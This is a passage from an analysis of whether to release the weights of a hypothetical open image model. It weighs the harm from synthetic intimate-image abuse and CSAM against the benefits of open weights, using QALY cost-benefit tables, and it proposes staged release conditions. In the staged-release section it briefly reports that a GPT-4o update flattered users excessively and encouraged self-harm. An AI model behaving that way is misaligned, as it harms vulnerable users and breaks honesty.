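*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that few researchers have studied the economic effect of open AI models, so it cites studies from related fields. One estimates that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national GDP worldwide in the long run. Another puts the contribution to the EU's GDP at €65 billion to €95 billion a year. The paper attributes the second figure to open science, but it appears to come from a European Commission study of open-source software and hardware.

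The reasoning behind these estimates applies to image models better than the numbers do. When many firms can reuse one free program or model, they avoid paying to build the same thing again. But the software figures cover decades of accumulated work on operating systems, databases and other programs that almost every business relies on. Programmers can also read and repair open-source code, whereas image weights published without their training data are much harder to understand. Image models also age quickly, because a new one can make older add-ons useless.

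Text models are a closer comparison. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed prices and use on OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many companies' models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones but handled 80% of the text. They then simulated moving customers from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better on standard tests, and estimated that the same switch across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025.

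Advocates could easily misuse that figure, because it measures savings that customers did *not* make. To estimate the savings they did make, Nagle and Yue simulated the opposite switch, from open models to closed ones, and got $350 million to $1.23 billion. Customers may have shifted toward open models since then. In a later snapshot reported by Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open models handled 69% of the text on OpenRouter. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, and it handles only about 1% of the market.

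Neither estimate applies to M directly. Nagle and Yue excluded image and video generators. They also excluded models that customers had trained further, and such training is how artists get much of their benefit from open weights. They left out the value of ideas that spread from open models to other developers, which they suggest could exceed the savings they measured. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* draws on the history of software to argue that open rivals push closed companies to innovate. That seems plausible for image generators too, but nobody has measured it.

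Developers also release models openly for their own reasons. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the model's owner, and conclude that owners release models mainly for longer-term gains. M's developer may reasonably want a large following, but it should not count its own future market position as a public benefit.

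### An estimate for Model M

M would enter a market that already has open models, so the developer has to account for the fact that honest users, like abusers, could use another one instead. Suppose people in M's country would make 200 million lawful pictures a year with the open version, saving two cents on each compared with a hosted version. Suppose also that 20,000 people need to run or adapt the model themselves, and that this is worth $500 a year to each of them. The last column assumes that other open models would provide 90% of the benefit anyway.

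| Benefit of open weights | Yearly value if M were the only open model (assumed) | Yearly value that M adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper pictures | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Private and customised work | $10 million | $1 million |
| Total | $14 million | $1.4 million |

M adds $4.2 million a year if other models would provide 70% of the benefit without it, and $140,000 if they would provide 99%. The share that other models can replace can differ between honest users and abusers. An illustrator can use a rival model with strong safeguards, but an abuser may find it useless. If M is the first open model to edit photographs convincingly on a home computer, both shares fall, because the same feature makes M useful and dangerous.

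The table leaves out research, tools not yet invented and the dispersal of power, because any monetary value for them would be a guess. The developer should list them beside the total instead of treating them as zero. Like the victim counts, the figures cover one country, although people would download M all over the world.

### "An antidote not a poison"

Advocates argue that openness makes AI safer as well as more useful. In 2023, more than 1,800 people signed a letter, coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". François, Péran and colleagues (2025) developed the case in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, which followed the Columbia Convening, a meeting of over 45 specialists. The paper's authors include staff of Hugging Face, Mozilla and Meta.

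Their central claim is that safety depends at least as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. When models and safety tools are open, more people can find faults, and communities can build safeguards that suit them. François and colleagues compare a system designed for harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose one to a hammer, which people can also misuse. They also quote an American government agency's summary of the view in computer security that the "benefits of open sourcing security tools for defenders outweigh the harms".

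The lesson from computer security does not apply well to this abuse. A company that finds a flaw with an open tool can fix its software before an attacker exploits it, but a woman has no similar fix for her photographs, and having her own copy of M would not protect her. Researchers can use open weights to build detectors for platforms, but these help victims only if platforms use them.

The hammer is a fairer comparison, because M is not a nudification tool. But no toolmaker can make a hammer that drives nails and cannot break windows, whereas M's developer has some control over what M learns. Kamachee and colleagues' reasoning about video models therefore applies to M as well. They conclude that developers who publish capable video models without filtering the data or adding safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm that they could have reduced.

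The point about systems is still a reason to build better shared tools. François and colleagues acknowledge that people who build open image datasets often lack the tools and expertise to remove CSAM. Black Forest Labs got help from the Internet Watch Foundation, but a university group may find that harder to arrange. The model's own safeguards remain just as important, because very few image apps on Hugging Face check their output, as Bouchaud and Semenzin found.

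Advocates also ask for evidence. The Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* presents the work of Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues as showing that there is too little evidence to judge the marginal risk of open models. It calls for a debate "grounded in science and today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". That demand is fair, and the evidence on many kinds of misuse was thin in early 2024. But the announcement does not mention that the same work found considerable marginal risk for synthetic NCII, which was already happening at the time.

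### Punishing users instead of toolmakers

Advocates want governments and platforms to act against the people who make and share abusive images, because the person who makes a fake chooses the victim and the developer of the base model doesn't know who she is. Kapoor and colleagues call a crackdown on derivatives made for abuse, and on the distribution of the images, "feasible and warranted". Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) likewise finds some measures "better targeted at choke points downstream" of the model. Restricting a base model affects everyone who uses it, while removing a derivative made to undress one actress doesn't affect honest users.

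Campaigners against sexual exploitation also want hosting platforms to act. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 complaint by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, that GitHub, a site for sharing software, was hosting tools for making fakes. One of the tools linked directly to MrDeepfakes. But enforcement has been patchy. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with this abuse and found over 29,000 models. The terms don't prove what any one model is for, and some of the models will be harmless, but platforms probably still have a lot to check.

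Punishment also depends on someone discovering and reporting the abuse, and only about a fifth of the victims in Thorn's survey had gone to the police. Child-protection organisations therefore put more weight on prevention. Kamachee and colleagues cite guidance in which Thorn treats filtering sexual content out of training data as a key defence. Some lawmakers also hold both users and toolmakers responsible. An Arkansas law passed in April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards".

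The advocates are right that derivatives and nudification tools make better first targets than base models. The developer is still responsible for taking its own precautions, because filtering M's training data doesn't prevent the police from arresting someone who misuses the model.

### Closed models and small models

Advocates can point to Grok as evidence that keeping weights private does not prevent abuse. Kapoor and colleagues had already warned against assuming that closed releases are "intrinsically more safe". M's developer therefore has to compare open release with the hosted service it would really run, including that service's failures. However, xAI could have stopped the abuse at any time, an option that the developer of an open model gives up.

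A more technical objection is to proposals that would require a licence for models whose training takes a very large amount of computation. Stanford HAI calls these proposals "mismatched" with synthetic NCII and AI-generated CSAM, because the image models behind those harms take far less computation to train than the largest text models. Such a rule would burden developers of large text models while exempting most image generators.

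This objection is correct, and victims' advocates have as much reason to make it as open-source developers do. But it applies to only one way of choosing which models to regulate. A rule could instead cover any model that produces realistic pictures of people, whatever its size. M's developer should also look beyond size in its own policy, since a small model that runs on a laptop may need more testing than a large one that doesn't.

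### The burden on small developers

Stanford HAI warns that liability for downstream harm is likely to "disproportionately damage" developers of open models. A company that hosts its model can monitor for misuse and reduce its exposure, but a developer that has published weights would be liable for whatever others later train the model to do. A large company could buy insurance or hire lawyers, while a university laboratory might stop publishing. Kamachee and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that staged release, for example, may burden small developers and academics more than large companies.

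However, developer size does not explain most of the missing safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues looked for safety measures in the published reports on ten popular open video models, including models from Alibaba and Tencent, and found no mention of post-training safeguards or staged release. They wrote to all ten developers, and one replied, with few details. Some may have taken precautions without describing them. But Black Forest Labs, which calls itself "a small team", still used data filtering, post-training and outside tests. It concluded that "performance, openness, and safety are not mutually exclusive".

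The objection is strong against a law that makes developers liable for every derivative, because determined retraining can defeat every known safeguard. It is much weaker against a duty to take reasonable precautions, such as the one in Arkansas, provided that courts expect less from a doctoral student than from Alibaba. M's developer can afford to train a leading image generator, so it cannot claim to lack the money to test one.

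### Lawful adult expression

Some sexual uses of image generators harm nobody, such as making erotic art of imaginary adults or editing a picture of a partner who has agreed to it. Most hosted services refuse such requests, so open weights are often the only way to make these images. François and colleagues write that people who moderate sexual content must distinguish consensual adult material from exploitation while respecting users' autonomy. Kamachee and colleagues write that some jurisdictions would probably protect consensual nudification as free speech.

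Much of the demand may be of this kind. About a third of the Stable Diffusion 1.x derivatives on Civitai had sexual tags, but when Hawkins and colleagues labelled a sample of Stable Diffusion derivatives, they found that only 7% depicted real people. If the two samples are comparable, roughly four in five of the sexual derivatives were not made to depict a particular person, even if every model of a real person was sexual. But someone can use a general sexual model to make fakes of a real woman. Kamachee and colleagues observe that making consensual and abusive pictures requires the same or very similar abilities.

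Consent is also a problem in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues cite Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), who found that some open datasets contain nude pictures collected without consent. A picture of an imaginary woman may therefore depend on photographs of real women who never agreed to their use. Building models for consensual use would require data from people who had agreed, and serious work to prevent abuse.

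Filtering sexual content out of M would therefore be a real loss for adults who want to make lawful pictures, and M's developer should count it. The loss is smaller than it first appears, because older open models that can produce nudity remain available and these adults would keep every tool they already have. Advocates rely on the same availability when they argue that one more model adds little harm.

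## Putting harm and benefit on one scale

On the assumptions so far, publishing Model M's weights would add 2,000 victims and $1.4 million in benefits each year. The developer cannot subtract one figure from the other until both are in the same unit. Of the four common ways to reach a decision, only full cost-benefit analysis requires a price for every harm and benefit.

| Method | Question | What the developer needs to know | When it suits |
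|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost-benefit analysis | Are the benefits worth more than the harm? | Added victims, harm per victim, the value of that harm in money, and the benefits | All the main effects have defensible values |
| Break-even analysis | How large would the missing figure have to be to change the decision? | Everything except one figure | One important estimate is missing |
| Cost-effectiveness analysis | What does a safeguard cost for each unit of harm it prevents? | The safeguard's cost and effect | The developer wants to reduce the harm and is choosing how |
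| Fixed limit | Does the release cross a line that no benefit can justify crossing? | Where the line is, and whether the release crosses it | Nobody should trade the harm for a benefit |

### From distress to QALYs

Health economists measure health losses in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, so someone who lives for two years with a 10% lower quality of life loses 0.2 QALYs. The percentage comes from a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death.

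Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, use QALYs to price the harm that crime does to victims in England and Wales. For each kind of harm they calculate

average cost = share of victims affected × loss of quality of life × duration × £70,000

where £70,000 is the British Treasury's value for one QALY. They give no estimate for synthetic NCII. The closest category is "other sexual offences", meaning those other than rape.

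| Emotional harm after other sexual offences | Share of victims | Loss of quality of life | Duration | Cost per person affected | Average over all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 23% | 3.0% | 15 months | £2,620 | £600 |
| Depression | 8% | 14.5% | 7 months | £5,920 | £470 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks | 18% | 13.3% | 19 months | £14,660 | £2,640 |

The published average for physical and emotional harm is £4,210 per offence, or about 0.06 QALY. The three rows account for about £3,700 of this. Physical injuries add very little, and the published tables do not show what makes up the rest. For rape, the average is £26,340, or about 0.38 QALY.

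The durations are the weakest part of the estimate. Haslam and colleagues class other sexual offences as "semi-violent", and set the duration of depression and anxiety halfway between their values for violent crimes such as rape and non-violent crimes such as fraud. Synthetic NCII involves no physical contact, so another analyst might put it with fraud. The assumed duration of anxiety would then fall from 19 months to two, and the total for the three rows would fall almost fourfold, to about £1,000, or 0.015 QALY. Two months seems too short, though, because many victims of image abuse report harm that lasts for years.

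The method also misses some of the harm. Haslam and colleagues use no weight for post-traumatic stress, so it counts only through the fear, depression or anxiety a victim reports. They weight depression as a mild episode. They leave out the effect on victims' families, and no emotional harm in their estimates lasts longer than five years. Their figures for how many victims of sexual offences suffer each emotional harm come from the previous edition, because the newer survey did not cover all of them.

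Other methods would give different totals. VISION's online calculator, *Estimating the costs of sexual violence*, estimates costs over the victim's whole life. State of Life's *Evaluating the wellbeing impacts of the Online Safety Act*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, is about measuring the law's effects through people's wellbeing. A wellbeing measure might pick up shame or withdrawal from public life that falls short of a disorder. Borrowing severity estimates from research on childhood sexual abuse would be a mistake, though. Hailes, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term outcomes of childhood sexual abuse*, found that survivors had 2.7 times the odds of depression that non-victims had, but this figure is for a different kind of abuse and isn't adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

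The developer of M can apply the official weights to the severity groups from the earlier estimate. It might use 3% for the 35% of victims whose distress fades in three months, 13.3% for the 20% who suffer for two years, and 14.5% for the 5% who suffer for ten. The average loss per victim is then

(0.35 × 0.25 × 0.03) + (0.20 × 2 × 0.133) + (0.05 × 10 × 0.145) = 0.128 QALY.

Some of that distress comes from other things the perpetrator does, such as stalking, which would continue without the image. Assuming these other acts account for about a fifth of the total, the image itself causes each victim to lose about 0.1 QALY. The calculations below use that figure.

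### The cost of a case in official estimates

Crime also costs money in lost work, medical care and policing. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) revised the totals in Haslam and colleagues' report after a new survey of police work. The total for rape fell from £48,000 to £42,200, and the total for other sexual offences fell from £6,540 to £6,030. The estimates of physical and emotional harm did not change.

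About £1,700 of the £6,030 covers lost work, health care, support for victims, police and courts. If these costs are in the same proportion to harm for synthetic NCII, they would add about 40% to the value of the harm. The £6,030 also includes £130 for security measures such as alarms. Haslam and colleagues advise against counting this £130 when a policy changes crime only slightly, because people are unlikely to spend less on security as a result.

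These figures are averages over all offences, including unreported ones. Haslam and colleagues estimate that for each sexual offence the police record, 18 others go unrecorded. A developer who multiplied the average cost by the number of police reports would therefore miss most of the harm.

Governments that assess new laws on intimate images often put a price on the costs but not the benefits. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) assessed a proposed set of offences for England and Wales, including the sharing of altered images. It valued the emotional harm at £3,700 per case in 2015/16 prices, using other sexual offences as a proxy. More prosecutions, prison places and legal aid would cost about £26 million over ten years. Because the Law Commission put no total value on the abuse the law would deter, the proposal's official net value was minus £26 million.

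It did offer an illustration, in which a 1% fall in reports under the main new offence would spare 96 people, a benefit worth over £400,000. At that rate, the law would have to prevent about 750 cases a year to cover its yearly cost of £3.14 million. That is roughly 8% of the expected reports, but a smaller share of all cases, because most victims never report the abuse. *Signed Criminal Law IA*, a UK government assessment of newer offences of taking intimate images, gives a net value of minus £81.9 million, and a minister still signed it. A negative total is weak evidence against a law if the analysis prices only the costs.

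### The balance for Model M

This example assumes that a QALY is worth $100,000. If M's release added 2,000 victims a year and each lost 0.1 QALY, the total loss would be 200 QALYs a year, worth $20 million. The priced benefits are $1.4 million a year, so the release would leave the country $18.6 million a year worse off.

The table repeats the calculation for the three estimates of added victims, which correspond to substitution rates of 99%, 90% and 70%. The severities come from the official figures and the estimate for M.

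| Added victims a year | 0.015 QALY (other sexual offences, with durations for non-violent crime) | 0.06 QALY (other sexual offences) | 0.1 QALY (assumed for M) | 0.38 QALY (rape) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | $2 million | $7.6 million |
| 2,000 | $3 million | $12 million | $20 million | $76 million |
| 6,000 | $9 million | $36 million | $60 million | $228 million |

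The severities at both ends are hard to defend. The lowest assumes that anxiety and depression pass within two months, and the highest includes addictions and eating disorders that follow some rapes. A more plausible range is 0.06 to 0.15 QALY. The upper figure is roughly what the calculation for M gives if 10% of victims, rather than 5%, suffer severe and lasting harm. Changing one assumption at a time then gives these results:

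| Assumption | Range | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution rate | 99% to 70% | $2 million to $60 million |
| Victims in the country each year, from all tools | 100,000 to 400,000 | $10 million to $40 million |
| Value of a QALY | $50,000 to $200,000 | $10 million to $40 million |
| QALYs lost per victim | 0.06 to 0.15 | $12 million to $30 million |
| Share of abuse that comes from open image models | 30% to 70% | $12 million to $28 million |

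The substitution rate changes the size of the harm far more than anything else. But it may not affect the decision, because honest users can also turn to other models. If the rate is 99% for both abusers and honest users, the harm is $2 million and the benefit is $140,000. If it is 70% for both, the harm is $60 million and the benefit is $4.2 million. In both cases, the harm is about 14 times the priced benefit.

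The result can change when the two rates differ. Suppose 99% of the abuse would happen anyway, but other models could provide only 70% of the benefits. The release would then cause $2 million in harm and bring $4.2 million in benefits. This might describe a model that is excellent at learning an illustrator's style but poor at editing photographs of people. The developer would therefore learn more from comparing the alternatives available to abusers and legitimate users than from refining either rate alone.

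These figures count only added victims. If M's more convincing pictures also increased its other victims' distress by 5%, as the earlier estimate assumed, the harm would rise from $20 million to $29 million. At a substitution rate of 99%, it would rise from $2 million to $12 million, and the benefit would no longer exceed the harm in the favourable case.

### Working backwards from the decision

The developer has no monetary value for several benefits of open weights, including research and the dispersal of power. It can use break-even analysis to work out how much those benefits would have to be worth to offset the harm.

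The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) used this method for the British law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. The department estimated that the law would cost about £3 billion over ten years, but did not know how much harm it would prevent. It calculated that the law would break even if it prevented 1.3% (range 0.9% to 1.7%) of the online harm that officials could price. A 3% reduction would bring benefits worth 2.3 times the cost. The priced harms included fraud, cyberstalking and contact sexual abuse of children, but not intimate image abuse, so preventing any of that would be an extra benefit.

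For Model M, any one of three changes would make the release break even:

- The unpriced benefits are worth at least $18.6 million a year in this one country.
- The release adds no more than 140 victims a year, which would require a substitution rate of at least 99.3% for abusers while the benefits stay at $1.4 million.
- Each victim loses no more than 0.007 QALY, the equivalent of two and a half days of full health.

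No evidence supports so small a loss per victim. A substitution rate of 99.3% is possible if M is unremarkable, but nobody could measure a rate that precisely. An advocate of release would therefore do best to argue for the unpriced benefits. Researchers already have other image models to study, so $18.6 million is a lot for one more, but it might be reasonable for the first open model of an important new kind.

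Break-even analysis makes disagreements easier to locate but does not settle them. Two people who accept every figure above can still disagree about whether dispersing power over image generation is worth $18.6 million a year.

### The cost of preventing harm

A developer that has decided to reduce the harm can compare safeguards without pricing the benefits of release. Suppose a safeguard has a one-time cost of $2 million and halves the number of added victims. In its first year, it spares 1,000 people and saves 100 QALYs. That works out to $20,000 per QALY, a fifth of what the example assumes a QALY is worth.

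With 6,000 added victims, the same safeguard would cost about $6,700 per QALY in its first year. With 200, it would cost $200,000 per QALY, and would have to stay fully effective for two years to bring that down to $100,000.

The assumption that safeguards would halve the number of victims is also optimistic. The earlier estimate was that they would spare only 420 people a year, which would put the cost at about $48,000 per QALY. The cost would be higher if the safeguard also made M worse at producing lawful pictures, because the developer should count that loss too.

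A one-off cost can make a measure look worse in its first year than it does over time. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) assessed hash matching, which compares files on a service with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. For a high-risk service with 700,000 monthly British users, Ofcom estimated that the measure would protect about three children a year from contact abuse. It valued that protection at £314,000 a year, or £107,731 per child. Building the system would cost £17,000 to £339,000, and running it would cost £33,000 to £150,000 a year. At the top of both ranges, the cost per child protected is about £168,000 in the first year and £52,000 in each later year. A service that looked only at the first year would reject the measure, even though its total benefits would exceed its total costs by the third year.

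Ofcom counted only contact abuse, because it found no estimates of the harm to victims when their pictures stay in circulation. Most of the harm from synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) comes from the pictures themselves, so a developer who copied Ofcom's method would have almost no harm to count. Ofcom has since recommended hash matching for adult images too, and its *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) mentions the fear that an image "might resurface online".

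### Objections to adding it all up

**The people harmed are not the people who benefit.** The Law Commission cites research suggesting that up to 90% of victims of intimate image abuse are women. Umbach and colleagues found equal rates for men and women, but more harm to women and higher rates among young and LGBTQ+ people. The benefits of release go to anyone who makes pictures. A cost-benefit total is the same whoever gains or loses. The people who save two cents a picture will not compensate anyone, though the usual defence of such a total is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

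The developer can respond by giving harm to victims extra weight. In the favourable case, with $2 million in harm and $4.2 million in benefits, any weight above 2.1 reverses the result. Choosing a weight forces the developer to state how much more the victims' losses should count, but it does not make the release fair to them. The developer should also report who gains and who loses alongside the total, because readers may choose a different weight.

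**Someone can be wronged without suffering.** If a man makes fake nudes of a colleague and she never finds out, she loses no QALYs. Taken literally, the method would even count telling her as a harm. But under British law, creating such an image is a crime whether or not the victim learns of it. A minister quoted in Solicitors Journal's *New law strengthens protection for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* called it a "fundamental violation of women's autonomy and dignity".

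The man has treated her in a way she had a right to refuse, even if some philosophers are right that nothing can make a person's life worse unless she experiences it. The developer therefore doesn't need to settle that dispute. The estimate of 2,000 added victims covers only people who know about the abuse. If half of all victims never find out, M would add another 2,000 victims a year. The developer should report that number separately and not give it a value of zero.

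Economists often value things by what people would pay for them, and rich people can pay more. The British estimates partly avoid this problem by using £70,000 per QALY for every victim and the same average wage for lost work. But the benefits of M still depend on income. The example assumes private and customised use is worth $500 a year to each person who needs it, though a well-paid hobbyist would pay more than a student with the same need. If the developer used local QALY values to extend the calculation to other countries, it would count the same distress for less in Mexico than in Denmark. Using one value for everyone is fairer, and the developer can check whether weighting the benefits by income changes the result.

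A person's rights should not be traded for savings to other people. If a victim loses 0.1 QALY and a QALY is valued at $100,000, the harm to that victim is valued at $10,000. Saving two cents on each of half a million pictures is also worth $10,000. Few people would tell a victim that her abuse was acceptable because half a million strangers had saved two cents each. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that putting a price on such harm "may seem reductive" to people who have experienced it.

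A defender of cost-benefit analysis can say that putting a value on harm is not the same as selling permission to cause it. Every developer has to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and that decision implies a value for harm even if the developer refuses to state one. This is a good reason to use QALYs when choosing between safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let many trivial benefits outweigh serious harm to a few people who never agreed to the exchange. The objection is therefore strongest against a full cost-benefit calculation and has little force against cost-effectiveness analysis.

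The figures look more precise than they are. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rounded its estimates to three significant digits "to avoid the appearance of spurious accuracy", but its break-even figure had changed a lot. The UK government's *The Online Safety Bill* put it at 3.1% for an earlier draft of the law. By the department's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), it had fallen from 2.1% to 1.3%.

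The saving needed to justify the law rose from about £201 million a year to £345 million, though that saving was a smaller share of the harm officials had priced (1.3%, down from 3.1%). The share fell because officials had priced about four times as much harm, roughly £27 billion a year instead of £6.5 billion, and only the later list includes fraud. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean that the law had become easier to justify, and the law's effect on any one victim may not have changed.

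M's $20 million is far less reliable than the British figures because it is the product of several guesses. The developer should always publish it with the range and the assumptions. A rough calculation can still be useful when one side is much larger than the other, and in the central case the harm would have to fall by 93% to match the priced benefits. Publishing the calculation also lets others check the guesses, which the developer would be relying on anyway.

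### Child abuse material as a limit

Cost-benefit analysis can give a harm a very large weight, but a large enough benefit will still outweigh it. Most people would not accept that reasoning for CSAM, because no number of cheaper pictures would justify publishing a model that makes it on request.

Part of the reason is that when a model cannot produce this material, the only harm to honest users is some side effects on ordinary pictures of children. The law is also stricter on this material than on adult material. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill EIA Child Sexual Abuse* explains that a photorealistic AI-generated image may count as a photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child under existing British law.

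A developer would also struggle to do the calculation, since it often cannot lawfully test for CSAM. Ofcom says even the £107,731 it used for each child is too low, because it does not fully cover long-term effects on mental health. A limit requires less information, since the developer only has to know whether it has exceeded the limit.

The developer can more sensibly apply the limit to its own conduct than to everything a user might do with the model. Whatever the benefits, it could refuse to train on CSAM and refuse to publish a model that produces CSAM when a user simply asks for it. A rule against releasing any model that someone could ever use to make CSAM would forbid almost every capable open image generator, because further training can restore what filtering removed. It would arguably forbid the models already in circulation too.

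Costs can still affect the precautions beyond that point. CSAM is illegal on every British service, but Ofcom considered cost when it decided which services should scan for it. It recommends hash matching to all file-sharing services at high risk, and to other high-risk services only if they have more than 700,000 monthly British users. Cost affected how much effort Ofcom requires from each kind of service to find CSAM, not whether the service may host it.

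### Whether synthetic NCII should be a limit too

The case for treating synthetic NCII in the same way rests on consent. A woman who has not agreed to a sexual image of herself has as strong a claim against a man who makes a fake one as against a man who shares a real one, and benefits to other people do not weaken that claim. British law now places something like a limit on the tools. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) describes new offences of making, adapting or supplying a thing for creating "purported intimate images" of a person. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets suppliers of AI tools whose purpose is to create fake nudes. On that description, the offence depends on the tool's purpose, not on how many people it harms.

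A strict limit is harder to apply to Model M because the model has many other uses. A model needs much the same abilities to make consensual pictures as abusive ones, so a limit of zero added victims would rule out almost any capable open photo editor, and arguably the next version of Photoshop.

A limit on the number of victims would be more flexible but harder to enforce. Suppose the developer decided not to release M if it would add more than 500 victims a year. The central estimate of 2,000 would rule out release, while the low estimate of 200 would allow it. The developer wouldn't have to value distress or benefits, but the decision would depend entirely on the substitution rate, which nobody has measured well, so a developer that wanted to release M could choose a higher rate.

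It would be better to limit what the model does as shipped. Someone who asks M to undress the person in an uploaded photograph will sometimes have that person's consent, but Bouchaud and Semenzin's records suggest that such requests are common on open tools, and consenting adults have other ways to make such pictures. Refusing to publish a model that readily complies would do little harm to honest users, and it would give the developer a limit it can test before release.

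The developer cannot eliminate the misuse that remains after the model passes that test without giving up open weights altogether, so it has to weigh the remaining harm against the benefits, with extra weight for harm to people who never agreed to bear the risk. On the example's assumptions, M with its safeguards would still add 1,580 victims a year. Even without extra weight, that harm is valued at $15.8 million a year, and the unpriced benefits would have to exceed $14.4 million a year to justify publishing the weights.

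## Turning the assessment into release conditions

The developer of Model M can widen access in steps, use what it learns at each step to reassess harm and benefit, and stop at any point before the weights leave its control. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because a developer can still change its safeguards along the way. They contrast two OpenAI text models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

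### Decisions to make before testing

Before it sees any results, a developer should write down what it will measure, which results would stop the release, which existing models it will compare M with, and who will decide. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on M and then learn that it fails 3% of its tests will easily find reasons why 3% is acceptable. Giving a dated copy of the plan to someone outside the company would make later changes visible.

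The developer has to make some choices before anyone downloads the model, such as whether to add a watermark to its weights. Some of these watermarks make the model behave in a distinctive way that outsiders can detect, so the developer might later find out whether a nudification tool runs on M. This is the evidence that estimates of attribution lack most. However, Casper and colleagues report that such marks are still hard to make both durable and unnoticeable.

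### What opens each stage

The stages for M might look like this, with all numbers assumed:

| Stage | Who can use M | Evidence that opens the stage | What would halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Checks of the training data for CSAM and sexual content | CSAM in the data, which would mean training M again |
| Outside testing | Testers under contract | Written thresholds and legal advice on the tests | M undresses people on a plain request |
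| Limited hosted service | 10,000 invited users | A test report with the filters on, and a way for victims to report images | More misuse than staff can review |
| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account | Three months of records from the limited service | Reports from victims that wait longer than two days |
| Weights for researchers | Named institutions under contract | Tests with the filters off and after further training | A leak, or a serious new finding |
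| Open weights | Anyone | The full assessment, with signatures | Nothing |

Sharing weights with researchers may also prove irreversible. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in August 2022, while Stability AI was still limiting them to researchers. The developer should therefore require almost as much evidence before giving M to a few universities as before publishing it.

Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model so that users run most of it and the developer keeps the rest on a server. This suits M poorly because attackers can often reconstruct a small hidden part, and a diffusion model would have to contact the server at every denoising step, which would make it slow.

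Any one of the people responsible should be able to stop the release process, but restarting it should require all of them to agree, because a mistaken release is permanent while a mistaken halt only delays the release by a few weeks.

### Who signs, and what victims' organisations contribute

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. M's developer could use the same division. The manager in charge of M would own the risk and write the assessment, and a safety team would support and monitor the work. Someone with no stake in the launch would check it, and a board committee would oversee the process and sign any decision to publish the weights.

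The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For M, the computing power matters as much as the rest, because a reviewer who cannot retrain the model has to rely on the company's claims about how well its safeguards last.

Helpline staff at victims' organisations have seen things that testers have not, such as which fakes get people into trouble at work and which ones blackmailers use. These organisations may also object to the developer's definitions. The EU ban on nudification covers exposed intimate parts and sexual acts, so it may not cover a fake of a woman in her underwear, even though that could ruin her in a small community. Victims' organisations should have a say while the developer is still choosing thresholds and designing the reporting route. The developer should pay them, spare them from viewing abusive images, and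 publish their objections in full.

The developer should not ask the charities it pays to approve the release. A small charity that depends on the fee would find it hard to refuse, and the developer could then use the charity's name to deflect criticism. For child abuse material, the developer can also set up reporting routes with hotlines, whose international network has 58 members, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026).

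### What a hosted stage can reveal

A hosted service lets the developer record attempted misuse while refusing the requests. Suppose M's public service receives 20 million photo-editing requests in three months, and 100,000 of them, from 20,000 accounts, ask it to undress someone. The developer learns how many of those users gave up after one refusal and how many kept trying. It could then use this data to replace the earlier guess that half of would-be perpetrators stop after five attempts. It also learns which languages its filters handle badly and how often a request got through.

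The 0.5% rate would be a poor forecast for open weights, because someone who plans to abuse a colleague has good reason to avoid a service that can link the request to his account and will refuse it. On the decoy apps that Bouchaud and Semenzin ran on Hugging Face, 61% of requests sought to sexualise a person in a picture. The rate on M's service would probably also fall as people learned that M refuses such requests, even if demand for fakes stayed the same, so the first weeks of records are the most informative.

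Ordinary hosting also cannot show what people would do with M after modifying it. Letting users train M further on the company's servers would be a closer test of open release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this as a step towards open release will typically not want to restrict the training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. The company cannot follow that advice as it stands for sexual images of real people, because it would be producing tools for abuse on its own machines. It could instead record attempts to train M on such images and refuse to run the training. This would measure demand, but testers working with consenting adults would still have to find out how well a modified M performs.

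### What remains possible once the weights are out

Black Forest Labs says it takes the usual measures, such as watching for misuse on its hosted services and among people who work with its open models, sending takedown requests to websites and businesses, and running an email address for feedback. It doesn't report how many requests it has sent or how many removals followed, so its account is evidence that its takedown process exists but not that it works.

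How much a takedown achieves depends largely on its speed. Suppose downloads of an abusive derivative halve every month. Removing it after a week would prevent about 85% of its eventual downloads, but removing it after five months, about as long as Hugging Face left some models up, would prevent only 3%. Copies on other sites would reduce both figures.

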